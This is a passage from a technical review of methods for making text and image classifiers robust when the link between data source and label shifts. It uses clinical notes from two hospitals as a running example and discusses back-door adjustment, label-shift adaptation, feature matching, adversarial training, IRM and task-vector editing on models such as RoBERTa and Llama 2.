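Averaging has another drawback when the same cue means different things at different hospitals. For an abbreviation like "neg", the adjusted prediction mixes the two hospitals' meanings even when the note is clearly from hospital A.

### Notes in one hospital's style with the other's name

The table is based on the assumption that the classifier attributes the difference in base rates to the source variable. But a classifier can fit the training data equally well by attributing A's high base rate to A's abbreviations, because the data include no notes full of those abbreviations that are labeled as coming from B. Step 2 requires a prediction for exactly this kind of note. If the classifier relies on the abbreviations, changing z doesn't change its prediction, and the average still depends on the abbreviations.

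Landeiro and Culotta's classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, and the penalty determines where the source effect goes. Suppose every note contains m style cues, each coded +1 at A and −1 at B, and that the source variable is +v at A and −v at B. To reproduce the base rates, all of these together must contribute ln 4 to the log odds at A. The smallest squared weights that achieve this divide the contribution between style and source in the ratio m to v². A larger v lets the source variable do the same work with a smaller weight. With ten style cues, and a penalty too weak to shrink the total, the result is:

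| v | Source effect left in the style cues | Adjusted probability, note from A without the keyword | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 54% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 75% |

The adjustment does not help with these notes at v = 1, but at v = 10 it works almost as well as in the ideal case. The original method uses two features, one for each source, set to v for the example's own source and zero for the other, but it works the same way.

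Landeiro and Culotta describe back-door adjustment in terms of "undertraining", where one highly predictive feature keeps the weights of weaker, related features too small. They give the example of a self-driving system that learned to rely on a ditch beside the road and drove badly where there was none. Back-door adjustment uses undertraining deliberately. During training, the source variable takes weight away from the style cues, and averaging over the sources then cancels the effect of the source variable itself.

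This reasoning applies to penalised linear models. A deep network could still build the source effect into its features. Ding and colleagues left back-door adjustment during fine-tuning for later work.

### Tweets and film reviews

The main test was to predict whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender standing in for the data source. Landeiro and Culotta inferred gender from first names and selected 6,000 users, split equally among the four combinations of city and gender. They recorded which words appeared in each user's tweets. They then resampled the training and test sets separately, varying the share of New Yorkers among men from 10% to 90%, and measured the shift as the difference between the correlation of city and gender in one set and that in the other. This difference can reach 1.6 in either direction.

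For differences of at least 0.6, adjustment with v = 10 and downsampling, which they call subsampling, were the most accurate methods.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy relative to adjustment with v = 10, large shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Discards users from the common combinations | About equal |
| Adjustment with v = 1 | Uses a weaker source variable | About 15 points lower |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Ignores gender | About 20 points lower |
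| Matching | Learns from pairs with the same gender and different cities | About 20 points lower |
| Summing out | Predicts city and gender together, then adds over gender | Up to 30 points lower |

In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the link between source and label didn't change, adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, so it is worthwhile for anyone who expects a large shift.

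Summing out failed because adding p(y,z|x) over z gives back the ordinary p(y|x), which still includes the old base rates. Landeiro and Culotta suggest that the method did even worse than ordinary regression because a joint model of city and gender needs more data.

The fitted weights support their explanation of why adjustment works. When the link in training was strong, words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight, while the weights of "makeup", "bestie" and other words associated with gender moved close to zero. Adjustment also corrected the signs of some weights. Some words pointed to New York overall but to Los Angeles among men and among women separately, an example of Simpson's paradox. As the training link became extreme, the share of such words grew quickly under ordinary regression but stayed roughly constant under adjustment with v = 10.

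Under large shifts, accuracy was low for v below 0.1, then rose by about 15 points and levelled off from v = 10. To choose v for a new task, Landeiro and Culotta resample the training data into many pairs of sets with different links, and pick the v with the highest

mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the model flags). A small λ gives stability more weight than average performance. On the Twitter data, the selected v was 10 at λ = 1, 5 for a large λ and 50 for a small λ.

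The second test used 50,000 film reviews. The label was whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Adjustment was again the most robust method, but the differences were smaller because only about 18% of the films were horror. Subsampling scored around ten points below the other methods because so few positive reviews were of horror films that it had to discard most of the data. Across both tests, adjustment with v = 10 beat ordinary regression at 19 of 32 sizes of shift, lost at 8 and showed no significant difference at 5. It lost where the link between confounder and label was similar in the training and test data.

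### Two shifts that nobody simulated

One trial used speeches from the Canadian parliament to classify members as Liberal or Conservative. The link between party and government completely reversed between the 36th Parliament, when the Liberals governed, and the 39th, when the Conservatives did. A model trained on speeches from the 36th could therefore learn to label the language of government as Liberal.

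Party and office coincide perfectly in the 36th Parliament, which has no Liberals in opposition, so no adjustment can separate the two. Landeiro and Culotta therefore added members of the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time and tested on other members of the 39th. With five added, subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points, even though a balanced set could then include at most eight people. Adjustment overtook subsampling once 58 members had been added. With all the additions, adjustment was about one point ahead, and ordinary regression had caught up with subsampling. So after a sudden reversal, discarding most of the old data is sensible at first, but adjustment is the better choice once the missing combinations are no longer rare.

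Tweets by members of the US Congress provided a more gradual shift. Models predicted the member's party, and the confounder was whether the tweet concerned healthcare. The models were trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between party and topic drifted by up to 0.4. Ordinary regression's F1 fell from 0.785 with no drift to 0.64 at the largest drift, where the adjusted model scored about 8 points higher.

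This is valuable evidence that source-label links change outside experiments, although other things about political tweets also changed over those years. It's also a severe test of the method, because keywords in the tweet define its topic, so the input always reveals z. The gain is consistent with the argument about weights, which says that a large v can make adjustment work even when no examples combine one source's style with the other's identity.

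### Adjusting for something that doesn't matter

Landeiro and Culotta extended the method to two confounders by averaging over all their combinations. They tested it on Yelp reviews labeled as positive or negative. When the confounders were the business's location and whether it sold food, adjustment raised F1 by up to 15% compared with ordinary regression and never lowered it by more than 2%.

When the reviewer's gender replaced location, adjustment still improved performance by up to 20% when the link with business type changed, but it did slightly worse than ordinary regression when the link with gender changed. The reviews contained little information about gender, and a classifier trained to predict it reached an F1 of only 0.64. The earlier result for linear regression implies that a confounder so weakly linked to the input causes little bias, so there was little to correct. But the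 source variable still predicts the label in training, so the model learns to depend on it even though it won't help once the link changes.

Before adjusting for the source in pooled data, it is sensible to check whether a classifier can identify it. Landeiro and Culotta suggest making the strength of the adjustment depend on how well the classifier does. When the sources are hospitals or websites, a classifier will usually identify them easily.

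### Sources that must be guessed

Errors in the recorded source weaken adjustment. On the Twitter data, randomly changing users' recorded gender steadily reduced the gain over ordinary regression. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* studies the case where the confounder is unrecorded and a classifier trained on separate data predicts it. Errors in these predictions make the label and confounder look less strongly linked than they are, which is called attenuation bias. The adjusted model then gives too little weight to the source variable and too much to the text.

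The paper tries two repairs. One drops training examples whose predicted gender is uncertain. This requires a strict threshold, and at 90% confidence only about half the examples remained. The other, correlation matching, first estimates the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_e/V_z),

where V_e is the variance of the classifier's errors and V_z is the variance of the confounder. It then flips predicted values until the observed correlation matches the estimate. The aim is to flip the likeliest mistakes first, though the published steps start with the most confident predictions, which would do the opposite.

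When the gender classifier had an F1 of 0.784, matching raised F1 for the city by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, almost as much as adjusting with the true gender. Dropping uncertain examples raised it by only a few points. Matching also reduced the standard deviation of F1 across shifts from 0.064 to 0.021. But when the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, matching did worse than leaving the errors uncorrected. On a harder task, detecting smokers, both matching and adjusting with the true gender lowered F1 by about 5 points when there was no shift.

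Hospitals usually record where a note came from, so the method is more relevant to a hidden source within a known one, such as a ward within a hospital, or to web data collected without a record of its origin.

### Clinical notes

Ding and colleagues tested back-door adjustment on the SHAC notes, using logistic regression and v = 10. They represented the text either as a record of which words occurred or as Sentence-BERT embeddings. Each training set had 2,000 notes and each test set had 500. In training, 50% of the UW notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes documented drug abuse, which gives a log α of −0.4.

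When positives became more common at MIMIC relative to UW, adjustment eventually raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 with word records and 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. When the balance moved further towards UW, adjusted models scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than ordinary ones. Ding and colleagues say this asymmetry raises questions about when the method applies.

The asymmetry arises from whether the shift strengthens or weakens the link between hospital and label, not from which hospital gains positives. UW already had the higher rate in training, so a move further towards UW strengthens the link and makes an ordinary model that associates UW with drug abuse more accurate. In the running example, if the hospitals' rates moved from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, predicting from the hospital would be 90% accurate, while the adjusted model would stay at 75%.

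Ding and colleagues also applied the adjustment in their study of fixed language-model representations, again with v = 10. The table shows the change in AUPRC per unit of log α. The overall share of positives was 48% for SHAC and 44% for HateSpeech, and log α in training was about −0.5.

| Representation | SHAC, ordinary | SHAC, adjusted | HateSpeech, ordinary | HateSpeech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
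| Word record | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Without adjustment, larger models had no consistent advantage at these settings, and Sentence-BERT had the steepest slope on SHAC. Adjustment made every slope shallower. On HateSpeech, it almost eliminated the slope for word records but left about a third of it for Sentence-BERT and half for the largest Llama model. Word records still had clearly lower AUPRC there.

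The ratio of m to v² suggests one reason for the leftover slope. Sentence-BERT describes each text with 384 numbers, and the largest Llama model uses 8,192. If many of these numbers reveal the source, v = 10 is too small to outweigh them. The word record of a short text has fewer style cues because it covers only a few words. This explanation is tentative because SHAC doesn't show the same pattern, but it would be easy to test by increasing v. Ding and colleagues also say the best v may depend on the size of the representation.

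Tan and colleagues recommend back-door adjustment for models whose performance drops steeply in a stress test.

### Keeping the source and updating its base rate

In the example, back-door adjustment gives 75% accuracy, while using the hospital correctly would give 80%. Giving the model each new note's hospital is not enough to reach 80%, because the model would still apply the old base rates.

In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024), Blaas, Goliński and colleagues work out when giving a model an extra variable is enough to keep it accurate under a shift. Their example is body mass index (BMI), which affects both the risk of an enlarged heart chamber and the heart's electrical signal. If more patients are overweight but the risk at each BMI stays the same, a model that includes BMI remains correct. In one simulation of a strong shift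 of this kind, a model without the extra variable did worse than random, while a model with it matched the best possible predictor. But if the variable's link with the disease is spurious and changes, including it can make predictions worse than leaving it out. Provenance shift by definition changes P(Y|Z), the rate of the label at each source, so the model needs each hospital's new disease rate as well as its name.

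#### Estimating the new rates from unlabelled data

Sun and colleagues call their solution test-time label-shift adaptation. They train a classifier to predict label and source together, then rescale its output by the change in how common each pair is:

p_new(y,z|x) ∝ p_old(y,z|x) × p_new(y,z) / p_old(y,z).

Adding over z gives the label's probability. The formula is Bayes' rule, and it requires p(x|y,z) to stay fixed.

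After the swap in the example, positive notes from A fall from 40% of the pool to 10%, and negative notes from A rise from 10% to 40%. The odds of drug abuse at A therefore shrink by a factor of 16, from 12 to 0.75 for notes with the keyword and from 1.33 to 0.08 for notes without it. Guessing "no" for every note from A and, by symmetry, "yes" for every note from B now restores accuracy to 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, training rates | Accuracy, 50% positive at both | Accuracy, rates swapped |
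|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Back-door adjustment | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Correctly updated rates | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Unlabelled notes can be enough to estimate the new rates. The keyword appears in 75% of positive notes and 25% of negative ones. In training, 65% of A's notes contain it. After the swap, 35% do, which is possible only if 20% of A's notes are now positive.

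Sun and colleagues generalise this with expectation-maximisation (EM). The algorithm uses the current rates to compute the probability of each label-source pair for every new note, averages these probabilities to get new rates, and repeats. For hospital A, the estimated share of positives would fall from 80% to 69%, 59% and then 49% in the first three rounds. After ten rounds it would be below 25%, low enough that all of A's notes get the answer "no", and it would then approach 20%.

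The method depends on good probabilities, so Sun and colleagues calibrate the classifier on held-out data from the training distribution. They also train it with an objective that imitates balanced data. Without this objective, the network might learn only the shortcut and have no useful label cues to combine with the new rates.

They tested this on handwritten digits, where the confounder was colour, and on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. Label and confounder were very strongly linked in both training sets, and 21 test sets ranged from one extreme link to the other. As in the table above, models trained the ordinary way got steadily worse as the link changed, while the performance of models trained to ignore the confounder stayed about the same. The updated models matched those models where there was no link and beat them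 elsewhere. On the digits, estimating the rates from 512 unlabelled images gave results closer to those with the true rates than estimating them from 64 did.

Benchmarks with less controlled shifts gave mixed results. The method raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.0% on CivilComments. The most common label-group pair was rarer in the test set than in training for Waterbirds, but more common for CivilComments. Sun and colleagues think that ordinary training benefited on CivilComments from features specialised for that pair. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the pair's frequency barely changed, the method and ordinary training were within half a point of each other.

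The update can be wrong if the way doctors write notes changes. Suppose A's share of positives stays at 80%, but its doctors start using the keyword half as often, in 37.5% of positive notes and 12.5% of the others. The keyword would then appear in only 32.5% of notes, and the method would estimate that drug abuse had dropped to 15%. The adjusted model would predict "no" for every note from A and be right 20% of the time, while the unadjusted model would still be right 80% of the time. Anyone adapting a model this way should label at least a few new notes to check that the estimate is plausible.

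#### Supplying the new rates directly

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, take the rates from records of labels and confounders. Their method, CoPA, needs no labelled images from the new site. It splits each prediction into two factors:

p(y|x,z,site) ∝ p(y|z,site) × f(x,z).

A network learns f, the evidence in the input. The first factor comes from each site's records and is the only one that changes at a new site. Here z stands for characteristics such as age and sex, whose link with the disease differs between sites. The same method applies to the two hospitals if z is the hospital and "site" means the period before or after the swap.

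For a note from A without the keyword, f is 0.57/0.80 = 0.71 for "yes" and 0.43/0.20 = 2.14 for "no". Multiplying by the new rates gives 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 2.14 × 0.8 = 1.71. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 8% and 92%, the correct probabilities after the swap. Nguyen and colleagues say that f is the same at every site. Strictly, f can differ between sites by a factor that is the same for every label, but this doesn't change which label is most probable.

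The trial of CoPA used about 70,000 skin images from ten sites, where the share of melanomas ranged from almost zero to 40%, with age, sex and lesion position as confounders. At both test sites, one with 21% melanomas and one with 7%, CoPA had a higher F1 than ordinary training and the robust methods tested alongside it. It also did best at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays after training at a single site.

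The comparison favours CoPA, however, because only CoPA used labels from the test sites to estimate how common the disease was at each one. Nguyen and colleagues divided each site's records in half so that no image's own label entered the estimate used for it, but CoPA still had a roughly correct rate for each site. That is a large advantage on F1, which depends on how many cases a model flags. Using the same rates to set the other methods' thresholds would have shown how much the rest of CoPA adds.

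The required records are easier to get for some tasks than for others. A hospital may know how many of its patients of each age have pneumonia without anyone looking at an X-ray, but if the label is whether a note documents drug abuse, someone has to read notes to find the rate. CoPA also needs the value of z for each new case. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld z and averaged over its possible values, CoPA only occasionally beat ordinary training.

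In their tests, more accurate rates generally gave a higher F1, and assuming that all labels were equally common usually worked badly. How precise the rates must be depends on how strong the label cues are. With the 75% keyword, any estimate between 25% and 75% for a hospital makes the prediction follow the keyword, which gives 75% accuracy. After the swap, moving A's estimated rate from 80% to 60% and B's from 20% to 40% is therefore enough to raise accuracy from 20% to 75%.

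## Trials of removing source information from the model

Back-door adjustment leaves source cues in the model and averages out their effect. Other methods aim to remove source information from the model. A network has an encoder Φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction, so f(X) = w(Φ(X)). If Φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds, every classifier built on the features satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the condition that keeps the risk constant under provenance shift. The requirement on Φ(X) is stricter than necessary, because the features can contain source cues that the classifier does not use.

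### Matching the features of different sources

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how features vary in each source. Let C_A and C_B be the covariance matrices of the d features at hospitals A and B. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of

(1/4d²) ‖C_A − C_B‖²,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Veitch and colleagues used for their penalties, can also compare features. The penalty is then ‖average of φ at A − average of φ at B‖², where φ is a transformation of the features.

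The standard versions compare all notes from A with all notes from B, regardless of label, so the goal is Φ(X) ⊥ Z. Suppose the only features are the 75% keyword and the abbreviation from the running example, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Feature | Share of A's notes | Share of B's notes | Difference in variance (CORAL) | Squared difference in averages (simple MMD) | Same, within each label |
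|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 65% | 35% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Abbreviation | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the last column separates the label cue from the source cue. The simple MMD penalty also discourages use of the keyword, but much less than use of the abbreviation, so a mild penalty could still help. CORAL's penalty is zero even though the abbreviation nearly identifies the hospital. It is exactly zero here because the percentages are symmetrical, but covariances never reflect a difference in averages. Tan and colleagues describe CORAL as matching means as well, but their formula contains only covariances. Their own objective, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, conditions on the label, but they give the versions of CORAL and MMD that ignore it.

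### Training against a source classifier

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) add a second classifier, g, that tries to predict the source from the features. The objective is

min over Φ and w, max over g: E[L(w(Φ(X)), Y)] − λ E[L(g(Φ(X)), Z)].

The source classifier g is trained to lower its loss, while the encoder is trained to raise that loss and keep the features that w uses. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and g flips the sign of the gradients passed back to the encoder. At the ideal solution, g can do no better than guess, which again means Φ(X) ⊥ Z.

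This goal conflicts with the task when label rates differ. At the two hospitals, the output of even a perfect detector of drug abuse predicts the source correctly 80% of the time, so DANN would penalise the detector. Conditional DANN (CDANN) gives the source classifier the label along with the features. The classifier can then reach 80% from the label alone, and the encoder is trained to keep the features from improving on that. CDANN therefore aims for features that are independent of the source given the label, Φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and a feature that matches the label perfectly meets this condition.

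Ding trained RoBERTa with DANN and with MMD, both without label conditioning, and plotted the features in two dimensions. On SHAC, notes from the two sources overlapped under MMD but formed clearly separate groups under DANN. AUPRC also varied less with α under MMD, where its slope against log α was between −0.01 and 0, compared with about ±0.3 under DANN.

The DANN result is strange, however. AUPRC was about 0.79 with the source-label link reversed but about 0.36 with the link unchanged. An encoder can raise the source classifier's loss by making its predictions wrong instead of uncertain, and if the classifier always predicts the wrong hospital, the encoding still contains information about the hospital. That could explain the separate groups, but not why a model with a training loss comparable to the others' would rank familiar data worse than chance. Unstable training or a fault in the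 set-up seems a more likely cause than a general property of DANN.

### One classifier for every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't try to hide the source. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal everywhere:

minimise Σ_z R_z(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
provided that, for every source z, w minimises R_z(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′.

R_z is the risk within source z. Under log loss, if w can be any function, the best classifier within each source outputs that source's P(Y|Φ(X)). IRM therefore requires these probabilities to agree across sources, which means Y ⊥ Z | Φ(X). The 75% keyword fails this condition, although it meets f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

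Bayes' rule explains the conflict. If patients with the same label have the same distribution of features at both hospitals, a patient's features multiply the odds of drug abuse by the same factor at each. But the odds start at 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B, so they end up 16 times as high at A. One classifier can't give the correct odds at both hospitals unless the features fully determine the label.

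| Features kept | Same classifier optimal at A and B (IRM) | Φ(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes |
| 75% keyword | no | yes |
| 75% keyword and hospital | yes | no |
| Perfect label cue | yes | yes |

In the third row, the features include the hospital, so a single classifier can apply A's base rate to A's notes and B's to B's. Ordinary training produces this classifier because it has the lowest training loss, so IRM does not change it, and accuracy still drops from 80% to 20% when the hospitals' rates swap.

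IRM would do better if its groups were periods with different label rates instead of hospitals. The keyword is right 75% of the time before and after the swap, so one classifier can use it in both periods. A classifier that relies on the hospital cannot be optimal in both. This grouping requires training data from more than one period. Balancing each hospital to 50% positives also resolves the conflict, because the keyword then implies a 75% chance of drug abuse at both hospitals. But ordinary training on the balanced data would already favour the keyword in this example.

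#### The practical version and its critics

IRM is hard to solve because its constraint contains a separate minimisation for every source. "Invariant Risk Minimization" therefore proposes an approximation, IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a classifier fixed at the number 1, and penalises the model for each source in which slightly changing that number would lower the loss. This checks only one way of improving the classifier, so a model can avoid the penalty without meeting IRM's full constraint.

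Tan and colleagues describe two criticisms of invariant risk minimization (IRM). Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on natural language inference, the kind of task in MultiNLI, and found little gain over ordinary training. IRM's advantage depended on the amount of data and on how common and strong the misleading correlation was. Ahuja and colleagues examined the case where the stable features contain all the information about the label. A model that uses a perfect label cue then satisfies IRM's constraint whether or not it also uses the hospital, so the constraint does not push the model to leave the hospital out.

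Ahuja and colleagues responded by adding an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the features carry. Yoshida and Naganuma later found that this version was consistently calibrated across sources. When a perfect cue works equally well with or without the hospital, the bottleneck can lead the model to use the cue alone. It is less helpful with the 75% keyword, because dropping the hospital would violate the constraint.

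### Why a source classifier is a poor guide

Researchers often test whether source information has been removed by training a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the source from the model's features. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a network for tissue images that learned from similarities between images while excluding matches from the same hospital. A probe's accuracy at naming the hospital dropped from 73% to 41% for lung images and from 68% to 43% for brain images. If disease rates differ between hospitals, however, a probe's accuracy can also drop because the features have lost information about disease.

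Some methods use a probe to decide what to remove. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe to predict the source, deletes the direction in feature space that the probe uses, and repeats until new probes can't predict the source. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show how this can damage a model that never used the source.

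Suppose a model has two features, m for the label and s for the source, and predicts drug abuse whenever m is positive. A perfect probe would use only s. But label and source are linked, so the probe learns weights of 0.6 for m and 0.8 for s. Deleting that direction changes the features:

m becomes 0.64m − 0.48s,
s becomes −0.48m + 0.36s.

The model's classifier still uses the first feature, which now depends on the source. For a patient with m = 1 and s = 2, that feature changes from 1 to −0.32, which flips the prediction. All notes now lie on a single line in feature space, so if the next probe uses that line, deleting it removes all the remaining information.

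Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe often uses m even when s identifies the source perfectly. Max-margin training maximizes the distance between the boundary and the examples nearest to it. If m also predicts the source for those examples, giving m some weight increases the margin. The proof requires this correlation only among the nearest examples.

A related result has been proved for adversarial training. Two encoders can leave a source classifier equally inaccurate even though one has removed the source information and the other has mixed it with the label features. Training can select the second encoder if the mixture gives the label classifier a larger margin. A source classifier that only guesses therefore doesn't prove that the source information has been removed.

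#### Tests on models that didn't use the source

Kumar and colleagues tested this with experiments as well as theorems. They trained "clean" models on data with only one value of the unwanted attribute. A sound removal method should leave such a model unchanged. They used RoBERTa on three real datasets and a simpler encoder on a synthetic one.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
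| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

On MultiNLI, null-space projection eventually reduced the clean model to random guessing at every correlation tested above zero. Accuracy on the Twitter datasets fell below 60%. Stopping the removal as soon as accuracy dropped didn't solve the problem. When the label and attribute agreed in 80% of the synthetic examples, the same rate as at the two hospitals, changing sentence length after this early stop moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

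The researchers evaluated adversarial training with a "spuriousness score", which compares a model's accuracy on examples that break the correlation with a clean model's accuracy on the same examples. If the clean model's accuracy is 80% and the other model's is 60%, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other datasets, even though the researchers had searched for the adversarial strength that removed the attribute best. Adversarial training also made a clean MultiNLI model start using negation.

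The theorems assume fixed features that separate neatly into label and source parts, and the experiments cover only two methods. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other methods based on probes will fail in similar ways. MMD and CORAL don't train a probe, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. A partial remedy for probes is to train each one only on notes with the same label, so that the link between label and source can't improve its predictions. Kumar and colleagues create their own clean probes this way, and CDANN uses a similar idea. This remedy doesn't help when a cue differs between hospitals even among patients with the same label.

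Kumar and colleagues recommend constraining the model's predictions instead of its features, or training on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted attribute. Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty can be used to constrain predictions, since it compares the model's outputs among examples with the same label.

### Subtracting what a source classifier learned

Weight editing starts after training. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights from θ_pre to θ_task, and the difference, τ = θ_task − θ_pre, is called a task vector. Adding it to the pretrained weights gives the model the new skill, while subtracting it weakens that skill. Ding used this to remove a model's ability to recognise sources, in a method called TAPER (Task Arithmetic for Provenance Effect Reduction):

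1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to predict the label, which gives τ_label.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same texts to predict the source, which gives τ_source.
3. Use the weights θ_pre + τ_label − λτ_source.

The scaling factor λ sets how much of the source-related change to subtract. For Llama 2, Ding trained only small matrices A and B, whose product BA is the change in a large weight matrix. This product is already the task vector for that matrix, which makes the method practical for large models.

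With two sources, the effect of subtraction also depends on which one the source classifier codes as "yes". If "yes" means hospital A, where drug abuse is more common, A's abbreviations raise both the source output and the drug-abuse output, and subtraction cancels some of the effect. If "yes" means hospital B, subtraction can raise the drug-abuse output for A's notes further. The coding is arbitrary in TAPER. Ding's revised version, DAPPER (Dominance-Aligned Polarized Provenance Effect Reduction), always assigns "yes" to the source with the higher rate of positives.

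A linear model shows what λ does. In the running example, the keyword shifts the log odds up or down by 1.10, and the hospital shifts them up or down by 1.39. Suppose subtracting the source vector once removes the hospital's effect exactly.

| λ | Hospital's effect on the log odds | Accuracy, training rates | Accuracy, rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 75% | 75% |
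| 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | −1.39 | 20% | 80% |

At λ = 2, the model uses the hospital as much as it did originally, but in the opposite direction. Someone who chose λ by accuracy after a full swap would select this model and believe it had become robust.

#### RoBERTa and Llama 2 on three datasets

Ding tested DAPPER on the two models and three datasets from the earlier comparison of model sizes, trying values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The "optimal" λ for each dataset was the value that gave the highest AUPRC on test data with the link reversed. Ding also estimated a λ for each dataset by averaging the optimal values from the other two. The table shows AUPRC with the link reversed.

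| Dataset | Training log α | RoBERTa, unedited | RoBERTa, estimated λ | Llama 2, unedited | Llama 2, λ = 1 | Llama 2, estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | −0.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Cognitive distortions | +0.7 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| HateSpeech | −0.7 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| HateSpeech | +0.7 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
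| SHAC | −0.7 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| SHAC | +0.7 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

With the estimated λ, DAPPER matched or beat the unedited model in every row. The best λ was usually around 1 for RoBERTa but only 0.2 to 0.4 for Llama 2, which performed very badly on SHAC with λ = 1. The way the source was coded also made a large difference. At a training log α of −0.7, where TAPER's arbitrary coding was the wrong way round, TAPER with λ = 1 lowered Llama 2's AUPRC on HateSpeech from 0.76 to 0.46.

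RoBERTa's slopes support the claim of greater robustness. At a training log α of −0.7, DAPPER with the optimal λ changed the slope from −0.211 to −0.135 on cognitive distortions, from −0.191 to −0.075 on HateSpeech and from −0.049 to −0.019 on SHAC. RoBERTa also treated the two sources of the cognitive-distortion data more alike after editing. Ding measured how much each word raised or lowered a prediction. Before editing, "Okay" lowered the score for distorted thinking by 0.41 in audio diaries and 0.25 in text messages. After editing with λ = 1, it lowered the score by 0.15 and 0.17.

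For Llama 2, the slopes tell a different story. The next table uses the optimal λ.

| Dataset | Training log α | Slope, unedited | Slope, edited | AUPRC with link unchanged, unedited | AUPRC with link unchanged, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | −0.7 | −0.198 | +0.152 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cognitive distortions | +0.7 | +0.214 | −0.269 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| HateSpeech | −0.7 | −0.095 | +0.121 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
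| HateSpeech | +0.7 | +0.171 | −0.175 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| SHAC | −0.7 | −0.017 | −0.007 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHAC | +0.7 | +0.021 | +0.002 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the first four rows the slope changed sign, as it would at λ = 2 in the linear example. The edited models did best when the link was reversed and much worse when it stayed the same. Ding measures robustness by the absolute value of the slope, which hides the change of sign. By that measure, the average for Llama 2 barely changed (0.119 before editing and 0.121 after).

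Much of Llama 2's gain on these two datasets therefore probably comes from overcorrection. λ was chosen for performance on a reversed test set, which favors overcorrection. Since the slope changes sign as λ increases, some smaller λ should give a nearly flat line. On HateSpeech at −0.7, the optimal λ was 0.2, the smallest nonzero value on the grid, so finding a smaller one would take a finer grid. Choosing λ for equal performance on mirror-image test sets would also make more sense than choosing it for the worst case in one direction.

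Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, also treat λ as the main control. They trained a model for each demographic group, added the resulting task vectors and varied λ. Some values reduced differences between groups while keeping accuracy competitive. They chose λ using an objective that balanced accuracy and fairness, which is a better way to tune DAPPER than using worst-case performance alone. But they added group vectors and did not subtract a source vector, so their experiments don't test DAPPER's central step.

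DAPPER's source vector may also contain label cues. In Ding's training sets, five sixths of the positive texts come from one source, so a classifier can partly predict the source by detecting the label. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for probes. Subtracting the vector would then weaken the label cues too. A simple test of how much this matters would be to train the source classifier on texts that all have the same label.

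### Masking weights in dementia detection

*Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Dual Filter. Its second classifier predicts the speaker's gender, the confounder that stands in for the data source. This classifier is trained only on speakers labeled healthy, so it can't identify gender by detecting dementia.

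The dementia and gender classifiers start from the same pretrained BERT model. Dual Filter records how much each weight changes during training, takes the k% that changed most in each classifier, and compares the two lists. For example, if weights 1, 2 and 3 changed most for dementia, and 3, 4 and 5 for gender, the lists share weight 3.

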